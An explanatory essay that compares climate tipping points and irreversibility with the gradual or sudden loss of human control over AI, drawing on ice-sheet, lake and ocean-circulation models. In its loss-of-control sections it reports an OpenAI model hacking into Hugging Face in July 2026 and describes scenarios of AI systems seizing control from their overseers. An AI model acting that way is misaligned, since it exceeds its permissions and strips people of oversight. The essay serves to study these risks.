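# Climate tipping points and loss of control over AI as forms of irreversibility

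## Gradual warming, gradual delegation and the claim that they are alike

A tipping point in the climate system is a threshold past which a change reinforces itself and lasts. An ice sheet past its tipping point, for example, keeps shrinking after the warming that set it off has stopped. Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a society could pass a similar threshold by gradually handing work and decisions to AI systems until people could no longer take them back. The climate half of this comparison is based on physics, models and traces of past climates, while the AI half is based mostly on argument.

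The Greenland ice sheet holds enough water to raise the world's seas by about 7.4 metres. Snowfall replaces some of the ice that melts each summer. When melting lowers the surface, the ice is exposed to warmer air at lower altitude and melts faster still. Petrini, Scherrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *A topographically controlled tipping point for complete Greenland ice sheet melt*, modelled the ice sheet under a series of fixed climates, each for up to 80,000 years. About half the ice remained at the end of the run with 3.2 °C of global warming above the pre-industrial level, and almost none remained at 3.4 °C.

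Other models that include the same effect mostly place the threshold lower, between 1.6 and 3 °C, while Gregory and colleagues (2020) found a smooth, almost linear decline in the ice sheet with no sharp threshold. *Bleaching, Melting, Slowing*, from the Potsdam Institute, reports that the world has already warmed by 1.3 to 1.4 °C and that Greenland may tip just above 1.5 °C. If a threshold does lie somewhere in this range, and warming rises towards it by 0.02 °C a year, the year of the crossing would look much like the year before.

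An invented retail firm can illustrate the pressures that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes. The firm already lets algorithms recommend products and plan deliveries. Next it lets an AI system choose suppliers, then screen job applicants, then propose investments. Each step saves money, and the firm could reverse any one of them the following month. But its competitors take the same steps, and a firm that insists on human review of everything falls behind. Young people expect this work to be automated and do not train as buyers. After some years, managers still sign the decisions, but nobody at the firm could make them without the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February 2026, includes a measurement of this kind of skill loss. Within months of getting AI support, clinicians had become about 6% worse at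 detecting tumours without it.

### Forcing, feedback and threshold

Sea ice and sunlight are enough to explain the vocabulary of the climate case. The greenhouse gas that people add to the air traps heat. Climate scientists call an outside influence of this sort, one that pushes a system away from its present state, a forcing. The extra heat melts some ice. Ice is white and reflects much of the sunlight that falls on it; open sea is dark and absorbs most of it. The newly uncovered water therefore takes up more heat, and that heat melts more ice. This loop is a self-reinforcing feedback: a change causes more change in the same direction. (Scientists often write "positive feedback", which does not mean that anyone welcomes it.)

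The effect of a loop like this depends on its strength. Suppose the forcing melts 100 square kilometres of ice and each square kilometre lost leads to the loss of another half. The follow-on losses of 50, 25, 12.5 and so on add up to another 100, so the feedback doubles the total loss and then dies out. If each square kilometre leads to the loss of another nine tenths, the total is 1,000 square kilometres. In general, an initial loss *L* and a feedback of strength *g* give a total loss of *L*/(1 − *g*), provided *g* is below one. Once *g* reaches one, each unit of loss causes at least one more, and the melting continues without further forcing until the ice runs out or some other process stops it.

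The strength of a feedback loop can change as the climate warms or the ice retreats. A system's threshold is the level of forcing, or of the system's own state, beyond which it moves to a different state. The threshold is a tipping point if self-reinforcing feedback drives the move and the change lasts. The state that follows depends on the processes that oppose the loop, such as a warmer surface radiating more heat away. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) explains that a self-reinforcing feedback combined with a stabilising one can give a system an alternative stable state, in which it settles after leaving the old one.

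*Nonlinear threshold behavior during the loss of Arctic sea ice* (2008) calculated that Arctic summer ice, which several researchers had proposed as a tipping point, is unlikely to cross a threshold on the way from year-round ice to ice-free summers. Open water loses heat in the dark winter months and refreezes, which offsets the heat gained in summer. In a still warmer climate, a sudden loss of the remaining winter ice becomes a real possibility. Global Tipping Points, in the *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* part of its 2025 report, also judged that Arctic summer ice is unlikely to tip, but expressed high confidence that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets have tipping points. Sea ice and ice sheets both reflect less sunlight as they melt, which speeds up the melting. A self-reinforcing loop therefore does not establish a tipping point, and the same caution applies to loops that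 people find in the spread of AI.

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) defines tipping as an abrupt change in a system's output in response to slow changes in its input. "Abrupt" here describes how the output changes relative to the input, and has little to do with how long the change takes. In the Greenland model, two tenths of a degree make the difference between keeping half the ice sheet and keeping almost none, but the loss takes thousands of years.

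### Delegation and loss of control

Delegation here means giving AI systems tasks or decisions that people used to handle. Most delegation is harmless, and people have always delegated to one another. The worry is that it could end in what writers on AI call loss of control.

These sources define loss of control differently. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a loss-of-control scenario is one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) operate outside anyone's control, and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The January 2025 edition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, had "no clear path to regaining control" instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase.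 The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a broader definition, in which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if only for a few hours.

These differences matter to the comparison with climate because the 2026 wording includes some cases that a determined government could reverse, though at great cost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Only a loss of control with no clear remedy resembles a tipping point in the full sense.

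The way control is lost matters as well as the result. In the story that most people know, an AI system turns against its overseers and seizes control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this requires a system with the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels took the episode as a sign that long-standing fears had come true. Whatever the episode proves, it was an event with a date and a victim, and people could respond to it.

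Gradual loss of control requires no hostile system and no plan, only useful AI and people who come to rely on it through a series of sensible steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "passive" loss of control and separates it from the kind it mainly discusses, whereas the *Singapore Consensus* puts both kinds under one heading. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, grades loss of control by severity, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict", and describes how society could drift into a "state of vulnerability" to it. The gradual form invites comparison with a warming climate, while a sudden seizure of power is closer to war or sabotage.

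### Who draws the comparison

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes the comparison most plainly in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which sets out two hypotheses about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event. Her standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligent machine that is given the goal of making paperclips and consumes everything, including people, to do so. On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens the systems on which society depends, until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

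She illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance has spread, and criminals use household devices to break into other systems. Societies live with these problems for years. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, markets crash and riots break out. Governments fail to coordinate because each is busy with its own crisis and the public no longer believes anyone, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. With public trust and working institutions, the same blackout might have caused only about a month of severe disruption.

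Kasirzadeh calls this path "structurally akin" to the rise in greenhouse gases, in which emissions that each seem minor together cause large and possibly irreversible changes in the climate. She also borrows the idea of a critical threshold, at which a small disturbance transforms a whole system, and compares it to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

The likeness shows that many small contributions can add up to a great harm, which is worth saying to anyone who looks only for a single catastrophic machine, but it does not show that the harm would sustain itself or that nobody could reverse it. In the same passage Kasirzadeh compares AI risk to the steady build-up of nuclear weapons, yet governments cut their nuclear stockpiles deeply after the Cold War, so a danger that builds up gradually can also be reduced. The collapse she describes also needs a trigger from outside the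 slow build-up, such as the attack on the grids, while the Greenland model loses its ice under steady warming with no trigger.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. This explains how a shock could reach everyone, but it explains less about why recovery would fail, and the world did mostly recover from the pandemic. She also considers the objection that so many interacting harms can't be predicted, and answers that this is a reason to monitor them more closely. She leaves open where the critical thresholds would lie, and lists modelling the feedbacks and finding early warning signals as unsolved problems. The accumulative hypothesis is a clearly described possibility, but it does not yet have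 the kind of calculation that the sea-ice researchers could make.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, could become "effectively irreversible". This would not require a crash, since the economy might grow quickly and look healthy by every usual measure while people had less and less say in what it produced. It would not require a trigger either, because companies that profit from replacing people would use their wealth to influence politics and opinion, and friendlier policies would make them wealthier still. Their account is therefore closer to the shrinking ice sheet than Kasirzadeh's is, since it relies only on steady pressure and a self-reinforcing loop. The qualifier "effectively" matters because no law of physics would stop people from taking decisions back.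 Kulveit and colleagues claim that people would by then lack the money, the votes that count or the skills to do it, and so far they support this with reasoning about incentives and little measurement.

### What depends on the answer

People usually learn to live with a dangerous technology by making mistakes with it. Something goes wrong, somebody investigates, and engineers or legislators change the rules. This works when people notice a mistake while they can still correct it.

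A threshold can break that condition. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) describes a model in which, at 1.6 °C of warming, the Greenland ice sheet has only one stable configuration left, with about 15% of its present volume. Warming of that size would commit the world to about six metres of sea-level rise. But the ice sheet can lose ice only so fast, so the measured rise might lag behind the committed rise for millennia, long after the people who could have acted had died.

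The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Gardels, describes something similar for AI. Before the "loss-of-control transition" comes an earlier one that is "much more difficult to perceive", when the time left before control is lost becomes shorter than the time needed to work out how to keep it. Russell says most of the people he talks to think this moment has passed. He is reporting conversations, not a measurement, and he has in mind highly capable systems that pursue their own objectives, but the same reasoning applies to gradual delegation. If rebuilding a lost skill takes fifteen years and the institution that needs it can hold out for only ten, the decisive mistake was made well before anyone felt its effects.

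If gradual delegation is not like gradual warming, the outlook is much more ordinary. The retail firm that has delegated too much has a bad year, hires buyers again and pays for their training. Regulators notice that hospitals have become too dependent on AI and require doctors to practise without it. The losses might be large, but people would see them in time to respond, and gradual AI risk would call for the same tools as other technological risks. Some recent assessments lean this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it "highly speculative" that losses of individual autonomy could accumulate until they cross thresholds for society as a whole. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios involving AI systems that act with some independence. It recommends continued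 monitoring because better measurement guards against both overreaction and inaction.

Thin evidence of harm does not settle the matter, though, because a society heading for a threshold whose effects show late would look, for a long time, much like a society with no threshold ahead of it. Russell recounts that the head of one AI company expects no effective government intervention until there has been a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and regards that as the best case, since the alternative is a larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. Even this best case assumes that a disaster will prompt governments to act, and gradual delegation might never produce one.

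## What it means for a change to be irreversible

Writers on climate and on AI both call the outcomes they fear most "irreversible", but they seldom define the word. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the full text of 996 scientific articles, 91 of which use the concept substantively. Only about a quarter of those 91 define it. Another 319 articles use the word in passing, more than a third of them alongside a warning.

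### The objection from time

If "irreversible" meant only that time runs one way, it would apply to every event and would not distinguish a melted ice sheet from a game of tennis. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) gives everyday examples of this broad sense. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back, and a couple who divorce have still been married.

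Sunstein replies that whether an act is reversible depends on how one describes it. Nobody can reverse "building this road in May", since nothing else will ever happen on that land in that May. But the government can reverse "putting a road on this land" by digging the road up. People can restore an earlier condition even though they cannot undo the event that changed it. If Greenland's ice melted, a colder climate might eventually rebuild an ice sheet of the same size, but the melting would still have happened.

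Even so, many lasting changes, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth, are trivial and call for no special precautions. According to Sunstein, people who worry about irreversible environmental harm have one of two further things in mind. They may mean a loss of options, where acting now closes off choices that people might want once they know more (economists call the value of keeping such choices open "option value"). Or they may mean the loss of something distinctive, like a species of tiger, which people do not value on the same scale as money. He thinks the loss of options fits climate change best and the loss of something distinctive fits extinction best. Sunstein (2010) gives the same two meanings in *Irreversibility*, which also discusses medicine and public health.

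Manson (2007), a philosopher, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible". For each, he identifies what kind of thing it applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. These distinctions help with the objection from time. In thermodynamics, as Buhr and colleagues explain, irreversibility is a neutral property of ordinary physical processes, and complete reversibility cannot be attained in the real world. The cooling of a cup of tea is irreversible in this sense. Someone who calls the extinction of the tiger irreversible means something different, partly that the loss matters. That part of the claim needs its own support, because evidence that a change is permanent does not show that it is bad.

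### Five senses

In debates about climate and AI, "irreversible" usually has one of five senses, and a single change can be irreversible in several of them at once.

A system shows hysteresis if it does not return to its old state when the forcing returns to its old level. An exact test would raise the forcing, bring it back to where it started and hold it there until the system stopped changing. If the system then settled in a different state, the change would be irreversible in this sense. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) describes the well-studied case of shallow lakes. Nutrients that wash into a lake feed algae, the algae cloud the water, and the plants on the bottom die for lack of light. Those plants had held the mud in place and competed with the algae. Dead algae then enrich the mud, which becomes a source of nutrients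 itself. To clear the lake, people usually have to cut the inflow of nutrients far below the level that clouded it, or remove the mud. In a stronger form of irreversibility, no cut in the forcing is large enough to restore the old state.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines irreversibility in terms of slow recovery. In its 2021 glossary, which Buhr and colleagues quote, a disturbed state is irreversible on a given timescale if recovery through natural processes "takes substantially longer than the time scale of interest". In its previous assessment, the IPCC compared the recovery time with the time the system took to reach the disturbed state, and gave centuries to millennia as the timescale of interest.

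The two wordings can give opposite answers. Suppose an ice sheet takes 5,000 years to melt and would take 5,000 years to grow back. Under the older wording, this loss is not irreversible, because regrowth is no slower than melting. Under the newer wording, it is irreversible if the period of interest is the next two centuries. Now suppose a lake clouds over in two years and clears in twenty. The change is irreversible under the older wording, because recovery takes ten times as long as the damage. It is reversible under the newer wording if the period of interest is a century, because the lake clears within that time.

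The newer wording is clearer, but whether a change counts as irreversible now depends on who chooses the timescale. Buhr and colleagues report that two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political" horizon of less than a hundred years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. They want the choice of timescale to be open to democratic debate. They also point out that a change may be reversible on one timescale and cause permanent losses on another. For example, ice may return over geological time, but any species that died out in its absence would still be extinct.

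The phrase "natural processes" means that a lake's pollution counts as irreversible if the lake would take a thousand years to recover unaided, even if engineers could clean it in a year. The phrase is clear enough for physical systems but awkward for societies, where only people's decisions could bring about a recovery. The nearest equivalent for societies is recovery without a deliberate effort to go back.

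A change is committed at a given date if past causes will bring it about even with no further human addition to the forcing. Strictly, such a change is unavoidable rather than irreversible, because it has not happened yet. Commitment is also compatible with some kinds of reversibility. Schwinger and colleagues (2022), whose definition Buhr and colleagues quote, simulated emissions that overshoot a target, followed by carbon dioxide removal that makes up the excess. They compared these simulations with one that never overshoots, and called a part of the Earth system reversible if it ended up within the normal variability of the run without overshoot. They stressed that this does not cover the change to which that run was committed. An overshoot could therefore be reversible in this sense while a coastal town still faced all of the sea-level rise in the comparison run.

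In the most absolute sense, a change is irreversible when it destroys something valued that has no copy, so that neither another example of it nor the information needed to rebuild it survives. Buhr and colleagues call this use "categorical", in contrast to uses that depend on a timescale. In borderline cases, it is unclear what counts as a copy. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that people's efforts to restore what was there are sometimes not enough, and that outsiders may never know whether they are. A replanted forest might have the same species as the old one and still not replace it for those who knew it.

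In the last sense, a change is irreversible when people could undo it in principle, but no actor is both able and willing to do so. Those with the power may not want to undo it, even if others do, or the task may need thousands of people to act together when nobody can organise them. Sunstein doubts that a clear line separates reversible changes from irreversible ones, since the question is often how large a burden reversal would impose. Whether that burden is prohibitive depends on who would have to bear it and how much they care. A change can therefore stop being irreversible in this sense even if the change itself stays the same, for example when a new government takes office. A claim that a change is irreversible in this sense is incomplete until it specifies which actors it covers and over what period.

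### Irreversibility and tipping points

The preprint *To tip or not to tip* (Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) argues that abruptness and irreversibility are neither necessary nor sufficient for tipping. Many readers assume instead that an irreversible change must involve a tipping point, and that a tipping point must bring abrupt, irreversible change. The IPCC encourages this by defining a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly".

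The IPCC's *Glossary* (2021) calls a change abrupt if it is substantially faster than the typical rate of change in the system's history. Other definitions compare its speed with that of the forcing, or with the time that policy takes. Ice sheets are losing mass quickly compared with their own history but not compared with the current forcing, so their tipping might count as abrupt under one definition and not another. An abrupt change may also be only a response to abrupt forcing, or an extreme event that soon passes, rather than tipping.

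The argument about irreversibility is less familiar, and the mathematics is simple. Börner and Dijkstra use the linear equation

*m* d*x*/d*t* = −(*x* − *x*\*) + *βF*(*t*)

Here *x* is the state of the system, *x*\* its resting state without forcing, *F* the forcing, *β* the shift in the resting state per unit of forcing, and *m* the time the system takes to respond. The equation contains no threshold and cannot produce tipping. Suppose *x*\* is 0, *β* is 1 and *m* is 50 years, and the forcing rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a century, then falls steadily back to 0 over the next. Then *x* is 0.18 when the forcing passes 0.5 on the way up and 0.66 when it passes 0.5 on the way down. When the forcing reaches zero again, *x* is still 0.37.

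Plotted on a graph, these numbers would form a loop like the one hysteresis produces, with a change that outlasts its cause, but only because the system lags behind the forcing. After another century without forcing, *x* has fallen to 0.05. If the forcing takes 10,000 years to rise and 10,000 to fall, *x* is 0.495 halfway through the rise and 0.505 halfway through the fall, so the loop has almost closed. True hysteresis leaves a gap however slowly the forcing changes. Kim and colleagues (2022), whom Buhr and colleagues also quote, likewise warn that an open loop in a climate simulation does not always mean complete irreversibility, since the system may still return if it has enough time.

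Confirming hysteresis by observation requires reversing the forcing. Nobody has yet reversed greenhouse gas forcing, so nobody has observed whether today's ice sheets would recover. Delegating work to AI raises the same difficulty. A firm that has never tried to run without its AI systems does not know whether it could. Even if it tried and failed for a month, its staff might only need longer to relearn the work.

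Tipping can also occur without irreversibility. Some systems have only one stable state but respond so steeply to a small change in forcing that they seem to jump, and they jump back when the forcing returns. Börner and Dijkstra count such a jump as tipping if self-amplifying feedback drives it and the new regime lasts at least as long as the transition took. Abrams and colleagues would call it an important transition but not a tipping point, because they require persistence, meaning that the system resists returning when the forcing falls back. Climate scientists who spoke to McKenzie for *(Almost) everything you wanted to know about tipping points* (2025) were also divided. Thomas Stocker's definition requires more than one stable equilibrium, while David Armstrong McKay said the change is often abrupt or irreversible, "but not necessarily in every case".

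The word "lasting" in the definition of a tipping point is ambiguous. It can mean that the change lasts while the forcing stays in place or that it lasts after the forcing has gone. The second meaning is the important one for the comparison with AI. If competition between firms drives delegation to AI, the worry is that people might be unable to resume control even after the competition had eased.

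Börner and Dijkstra also propose a test. They fit a linear model with inertia to a system's record, then check whether the model keeps failing after a suspected transition and whether a known feedback explains the failure. They applied the test to a climate model's simulations of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. The circulation recovered under intermediate emissions but settled into a much weaker state under high emissions. A linear model fitted to the recovery underestimated the weakening in the high-emissions run by more than five million cubic metres per second. The test can identify tipping only after it has happened, and a poorly chosen linear model can give the wrong answer. Börner and Dijkstra leave open how their definition would apply to social and technical systems, so the test cannot yet be used for delegation to AI.

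### Six hard cases

An extinct species is the clearest case of something with no copy. Restoring its habitat does not bring it back, and no natural process will on any timescale. Unwillingness is hardly the obstacle, because nobody is able to restore it. If a laboratory had frozen cells and a method of breeding animals from them, the species' return would depend on whether somebody chose to restore it.

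Past emissions have already committed the world to further sea-level rise. Part of the rise comes from seawater expanding as heat spreads slowly into the deep ocean, and this is mostly inertia, as in the linear equation above. Another part comes from ice sheets, which may show hysteresis if they have crossed a threshold. Recovery would be too slow to matter to anyone alive. In principle, people could cool the planet by removing greenhouse gases from the air, but nobody can do this today on the scale required, and Abrams and colleagues judge that actively restoring an ice sheet is technologically infeasible.

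The QWERTY keyboard dates from the typewriters of the 1870s, and whatever reasons their makers had for the layout do not apply to a phone's touchscreen. The layout has outlasted its cause, which resembles hysteresis. Nothing has been destroyed, since other layouts exist and a determined typist can learn one. But manufacturers supply the layout typists already know, which is the one new typists then learn, so nobody is both able and willing to switch everyone to another. Abrams and colleagues call this kind of trap lock-in, in which early choices limit later ones even after better alternatives appear. The keyboard also shows that a change can be very hard to reverse and matter very little.

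Suppose a country closes its last nuclear power station and stops training engineers. If it later changes its mind, it cannot simply restart the industry, because the suppliers have moved to other work and the people who knew how to build a reactor have retired. The designs still exist, and other countries still have engineers, though some of the know-how may never have been written down. Whether the closure is irreversible depends mostly on the timescale. The country cannot rebuild the industry in time to supply electricity within five years, but it probably can within fifty if it is willing to pay. The closure also involves some commitment, because the loss of skill is settled when training stops but shows only when the last experienced staff leave. Of the six cases, this is the closest to the gradual loss of skills through delegation.

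A long-lived dictatorship may outlast the crisis that brought it to power. Abrams and colleagues mention repression and co-option (buying the loyalty of possible opponents) among the processes that stabilise a social system. Many citizens want to end the regime but cannot do it alone, and the rulers, who could, do not want to. Such a regime can last a lifetime and then fall within weeks, once enough dissatisfaction and organisation have built up for a disputed election or a peaceful protest to set off a transition to democracy. The deaths of the people it killed are permanent even if the regime ends.

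The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model. A company that publishes the weights can later delete its own copy and withdraw the download, but it cannot delete the copies that others have made. Every holder could in principle erase the file, but in practice nobody can make them all do it. Published weights are irrecoverable because too many copies exist, unlike an extinct species, which is irrecoverable because none is left. Later uses of the model are also partly committed, since the publisher cannot prevent them, though people may still defend against them.

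| Sense | Extinct species | Sea-level rise from past emissions | QWERTY keyboard | Closed nuclear industry | Long-lived dictatorship | Published AI model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | Yes | Possible for the ice, not for warming water | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Slow recovery | Yes, on any timescale | Yes, over centuries | Yes, so far | Over years, not over a century | Often, over one lifetime | Yes, though the model becomes outdated |
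| Commitment | No, the loss is complete | Yes | No | Partly, through fading skills | No | Partly, through later uses |
| No copy left | Yes | No | No | Partly, for unwritten know-how | Not for the regime, but for its victims | No |
| Nobody able and willing | Does not apply | Yes, at present | Yes | Depends on the country | Yes, until it falls | Yes |

People may mean different things by "irreversible". For example, two officials might be discussing whether a company should publish a model's weights. One says the step is irreversible because nobody will be able to recall the copies. The other disagrees because newer models will have made this one unimportant in three years. They may agree on every fact, but the first means that no actor could undo the publication, while the second is asking how soon its effects will fade.

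The same confusion can affect arguments about gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues' claim that it could become "effectively irreversible" belongs mainly in the last row. A critic who replies that people can always switch a machine off shows only that reversal is possible in principle. To refute the claim, the critic would have to name an actor who would still be able and willing to reverse the change. The claim's defenders would have to show that no such actor or alliance would remain, and for how long. The history of dictatorships suggests that this is hard to know in advance.

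## How slow warming can push a system past a threshold

If a lake stays cloudy after the inflow of nutrients has fallen back to its old level, something must be holding it in its new state. Abrams and colleagues require a tipping point to have three properties, which together explain how this happens: self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence.

They measure the feedback by its loop gain, *g*, which compares each round of change with the one before:

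next change = *g* × last change

In ten rounds of feedback, a disturbance shrinks to about a third of its original size if *g* is 0.9 and grows to 2.6 times its original size if *g* is 1.1. Change sustains itself once *g* reaches 1, as in the calculations for melting sea ice. This is also why a microphone too close to its loudspeaker squeals until somebody intervenes.

Threshold behaviour means that a small further change in conditions produces a large change in the system. Below the threshold, stabilising feedbacks dominate and the system may respond only slightly. Persistence means only that the system does not return to its earlier state by itself, so Abrams and colleagues count the collapse of a power grid as persistent even though engineers can repair it. They do not count the spread of smartphones as tipping because it had no sharp threshold, even though network effects drove it and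 locked users in.

### A model with two resting states

A standard textbook equation has all three properties:

d*x*/d*t* = *F* + *x* − *x*³

Here *x* is the state of the system and *F* is the forcing. The left-hand side is the rate at which *x* changes, so *x* rises when it is positive, falls when it is negative, and stays the same when it is zero.

With no forcing (*F* = 0), the speed at *x* = −1 is −1 + 1 = 0, so the system stays there. If something nudges *x* up to −0.9, the speed becomes −0.9 + 0.729 = −0.171, and *x* falls back towards −1. If it nudges *x* down to −1.1, the speed becomes +0.231, and *x* rises back. The state at −1 is therefore stable, as is the state at +1 by a similar calculation.

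The speed is also zero at *x* = 0, but this resting point is unstable. From 0.1 the system drifts up to +1, and from −0.1 it drifts down to −1. Zero therefore separates two basins of attraction. A basin of attraction is the set of starting conditions from which a system settles into one particular stable state. The system is like a ball in a landscape with two valleys, at −1 and +1, and a hilltop between them.

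The term *x* is the self-reinforcing feedback because it pushes *x* further from zero, and the term −*x*³ opposes it. If *x* moves from −1 to −0.99, the first term adds 0.01 to the speed and the second subtracts about 0.03. The reinforcing push is a third as strong as the opposing one, so the loop gain is about 0.33. The opposing push weakens as *x* gets closer to zero, so the loop gain rises.

Now raise *F* slowly, giving *x* time to settle at every step. The table shows where the resting points lie.

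| Forcing *F* | Lower stable state | Hilltop | Upper stable state | Loop gain at lower state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 | 0.84 |
| 0.385 (threshold) | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | none | none | 1.16 | – |

As the forcing grows, the lower valley and the hilltop move closer together. At *F* of about 0.385 they meet and disappear, just as the loop gain reaches 1. Mathematicians call this meeting of a stable and an unstable state a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. Beyond that point the speed is positive everywhere below the upper state, so *x* climbs to about 1.15. As *F* rose from 0 to the threshold, *x* moved by only 0.42. The jump is four times as large, and at the threshold an extremely small increase in *F* sets it off.

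Bringing *F* back to 0.38 does not undo the jump, because the upper state still exists there and *x* is already in it. Even at *F* = 0, *x* rests at +1, whereas before the jump it rested at −1. *F* has to fall to about −0.385 before the upper state vanishes and *x* drops to about −1.15. Between −0.385 and 0.385 the system has two stable states, and its history determines which one it occupies. If *F* stood for something that cannot go below zero, such as the flow of nutrients into a lake, no cut in the forcing would restore the old state.

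The jump can also start slowly. At *F* = 0.395, just past the threshold, the system's speed at the point where the valley used to be is only 0.01. A system slightly past its threshold may therefore seem unchanged for some time.

### Salt and heat in the Atlantic

The Atlantic overturning circulation has a feedback of this kind. It carries warm, salty surface water north, where the water cools, becomes denser, sinks and returns south at depth. Rain and meltwater make the northern water fresher and therefore less dense, which hinders sinking. If extra fresh water weakens the circulation, less salt arrives from the south, so the northern water becomes fresher still and the circulation weakens further.

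The oceanographer Henry Stommel analysed these opposing effects of heat and salt in *Thermohaline convection with two stable regimes of flow* (1961). He imagined well-stirred vessels of water with porous walls that let heat through faster than salt. The temperatures therefore settle quickly, while the saltiness changes more slowly and depends on how fast water flows between the vessels. The paper attracted little attention at first. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *A Journey Through the Reception History of a Key Oceanographic Publication*, it now underpins much, if not all, of the research on whether the Atlantic circulation is stable.

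Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, use a simplified version that treats the temperatures as constant:

d*y*/d*t* = *F* − *y*[1 + 6.2(1 − *y*)²]

In this equation *y* is the difference in saltiness between the tropical and northern water, scaled so that a value of 1 cancels the effect of temperature on density. *F* is the fresh water added to the North Atlantic. The expression in square brackets measures how fast the two bodies of water exchange salt, and the strength of the circulation is proportional to it.

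With the values that Ritchie and colleagues use for ocean size and mixing speed, *F* = 1.1 allows two steady circulations, of about 9 and 2 million cubic metres per second. If *F* rises slowly, the strong circulation weakens to about 6 million. Just below *F* = 1.3, the strong steady state vanishes and the flow drops to a little over 2 million. The strong circulation returns only if *F* falls to about 0.96.

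Stommel's model reduces an ocean to two boxes and leaves out the winds over the Southern Ocean that also help drive the circulation. It shows that heat and salt together can produce two stable states and a threshold, but it is too simple to give a good estimate of where the real threshold lies.

Both models also have only one forcing, whereas real systems usually have several. Abrams and colleagues point out that the Amazon rainforest's stability depends on at least temperature, rainfall, the intensity of the dry season and the extent of deforestation. Under some combinations the forest might survive the loss of half its trees, and under others it might collapse after losing a fifth. The threshold for deforestation therefore depends on the other forcings, and a level that is safe today may become dangerous as the climate warms.

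### Tipping through speed and through chance

In the fold model, slow forcing removes the steady state the system was in. A system can also tip while that state still exists, if conditions change too fast. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) describes this as a failure to track a moving steady state.

*Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) uses an image similar to the landscape with its ball and valleys. Suppose that changing conditions shift the whole landscape sideways without altering its shape. If the landscape moves slowly, the ball moves with it and stays near the bottom of its valley. If the landscape moves fast and far enough, the hilltop passes underneath the ball, which then rolls into the other valley.

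If the landscape of the cubic equation slides left at a steady speed, with the ball starting in the left-hand valley, the ball is pushed right relative to the landscape. The effect is exactly that of a constant forcing *F* equal to the speed of the slide. At a speed of 0.3, the ball settles about 0.21 behind the bottom of its valley and keeps up with it. Above 0.385, the ball ends up on the far side of the hill if the slide continues long enough, even though its old valley is as deep as ever. The hilltop starts one unit from the ball, so a slide of less than one unit cannot tip it at any speed.

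Börner and Dijkstra describe runs of a comprehensive climate model in which the Atlantic circulation tipped when carbon dioxide rose by 2.5 parts per million a year but not when it rose by 0.5. In this model, the circulation tends to weaken when carbon dioxide rises quickly but can strengthen when the rise is spread over many centuries. For a system like this, limiting the total amount of carbon dioxide would not be enough without also limiting how fast it rises.

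Rapidly reversing the forcing can cause the same problem, which Ritchie and colleagues call "return tipping." If the stable state moves a long way as the forcing falls, the system may fail to follow it back. A manager who sees a threshold ahead and reverses the forcing as fast as possible could cause the change they were trying to prevent. This does not happen in every system, because it depends on how the stable states move with the forcing.

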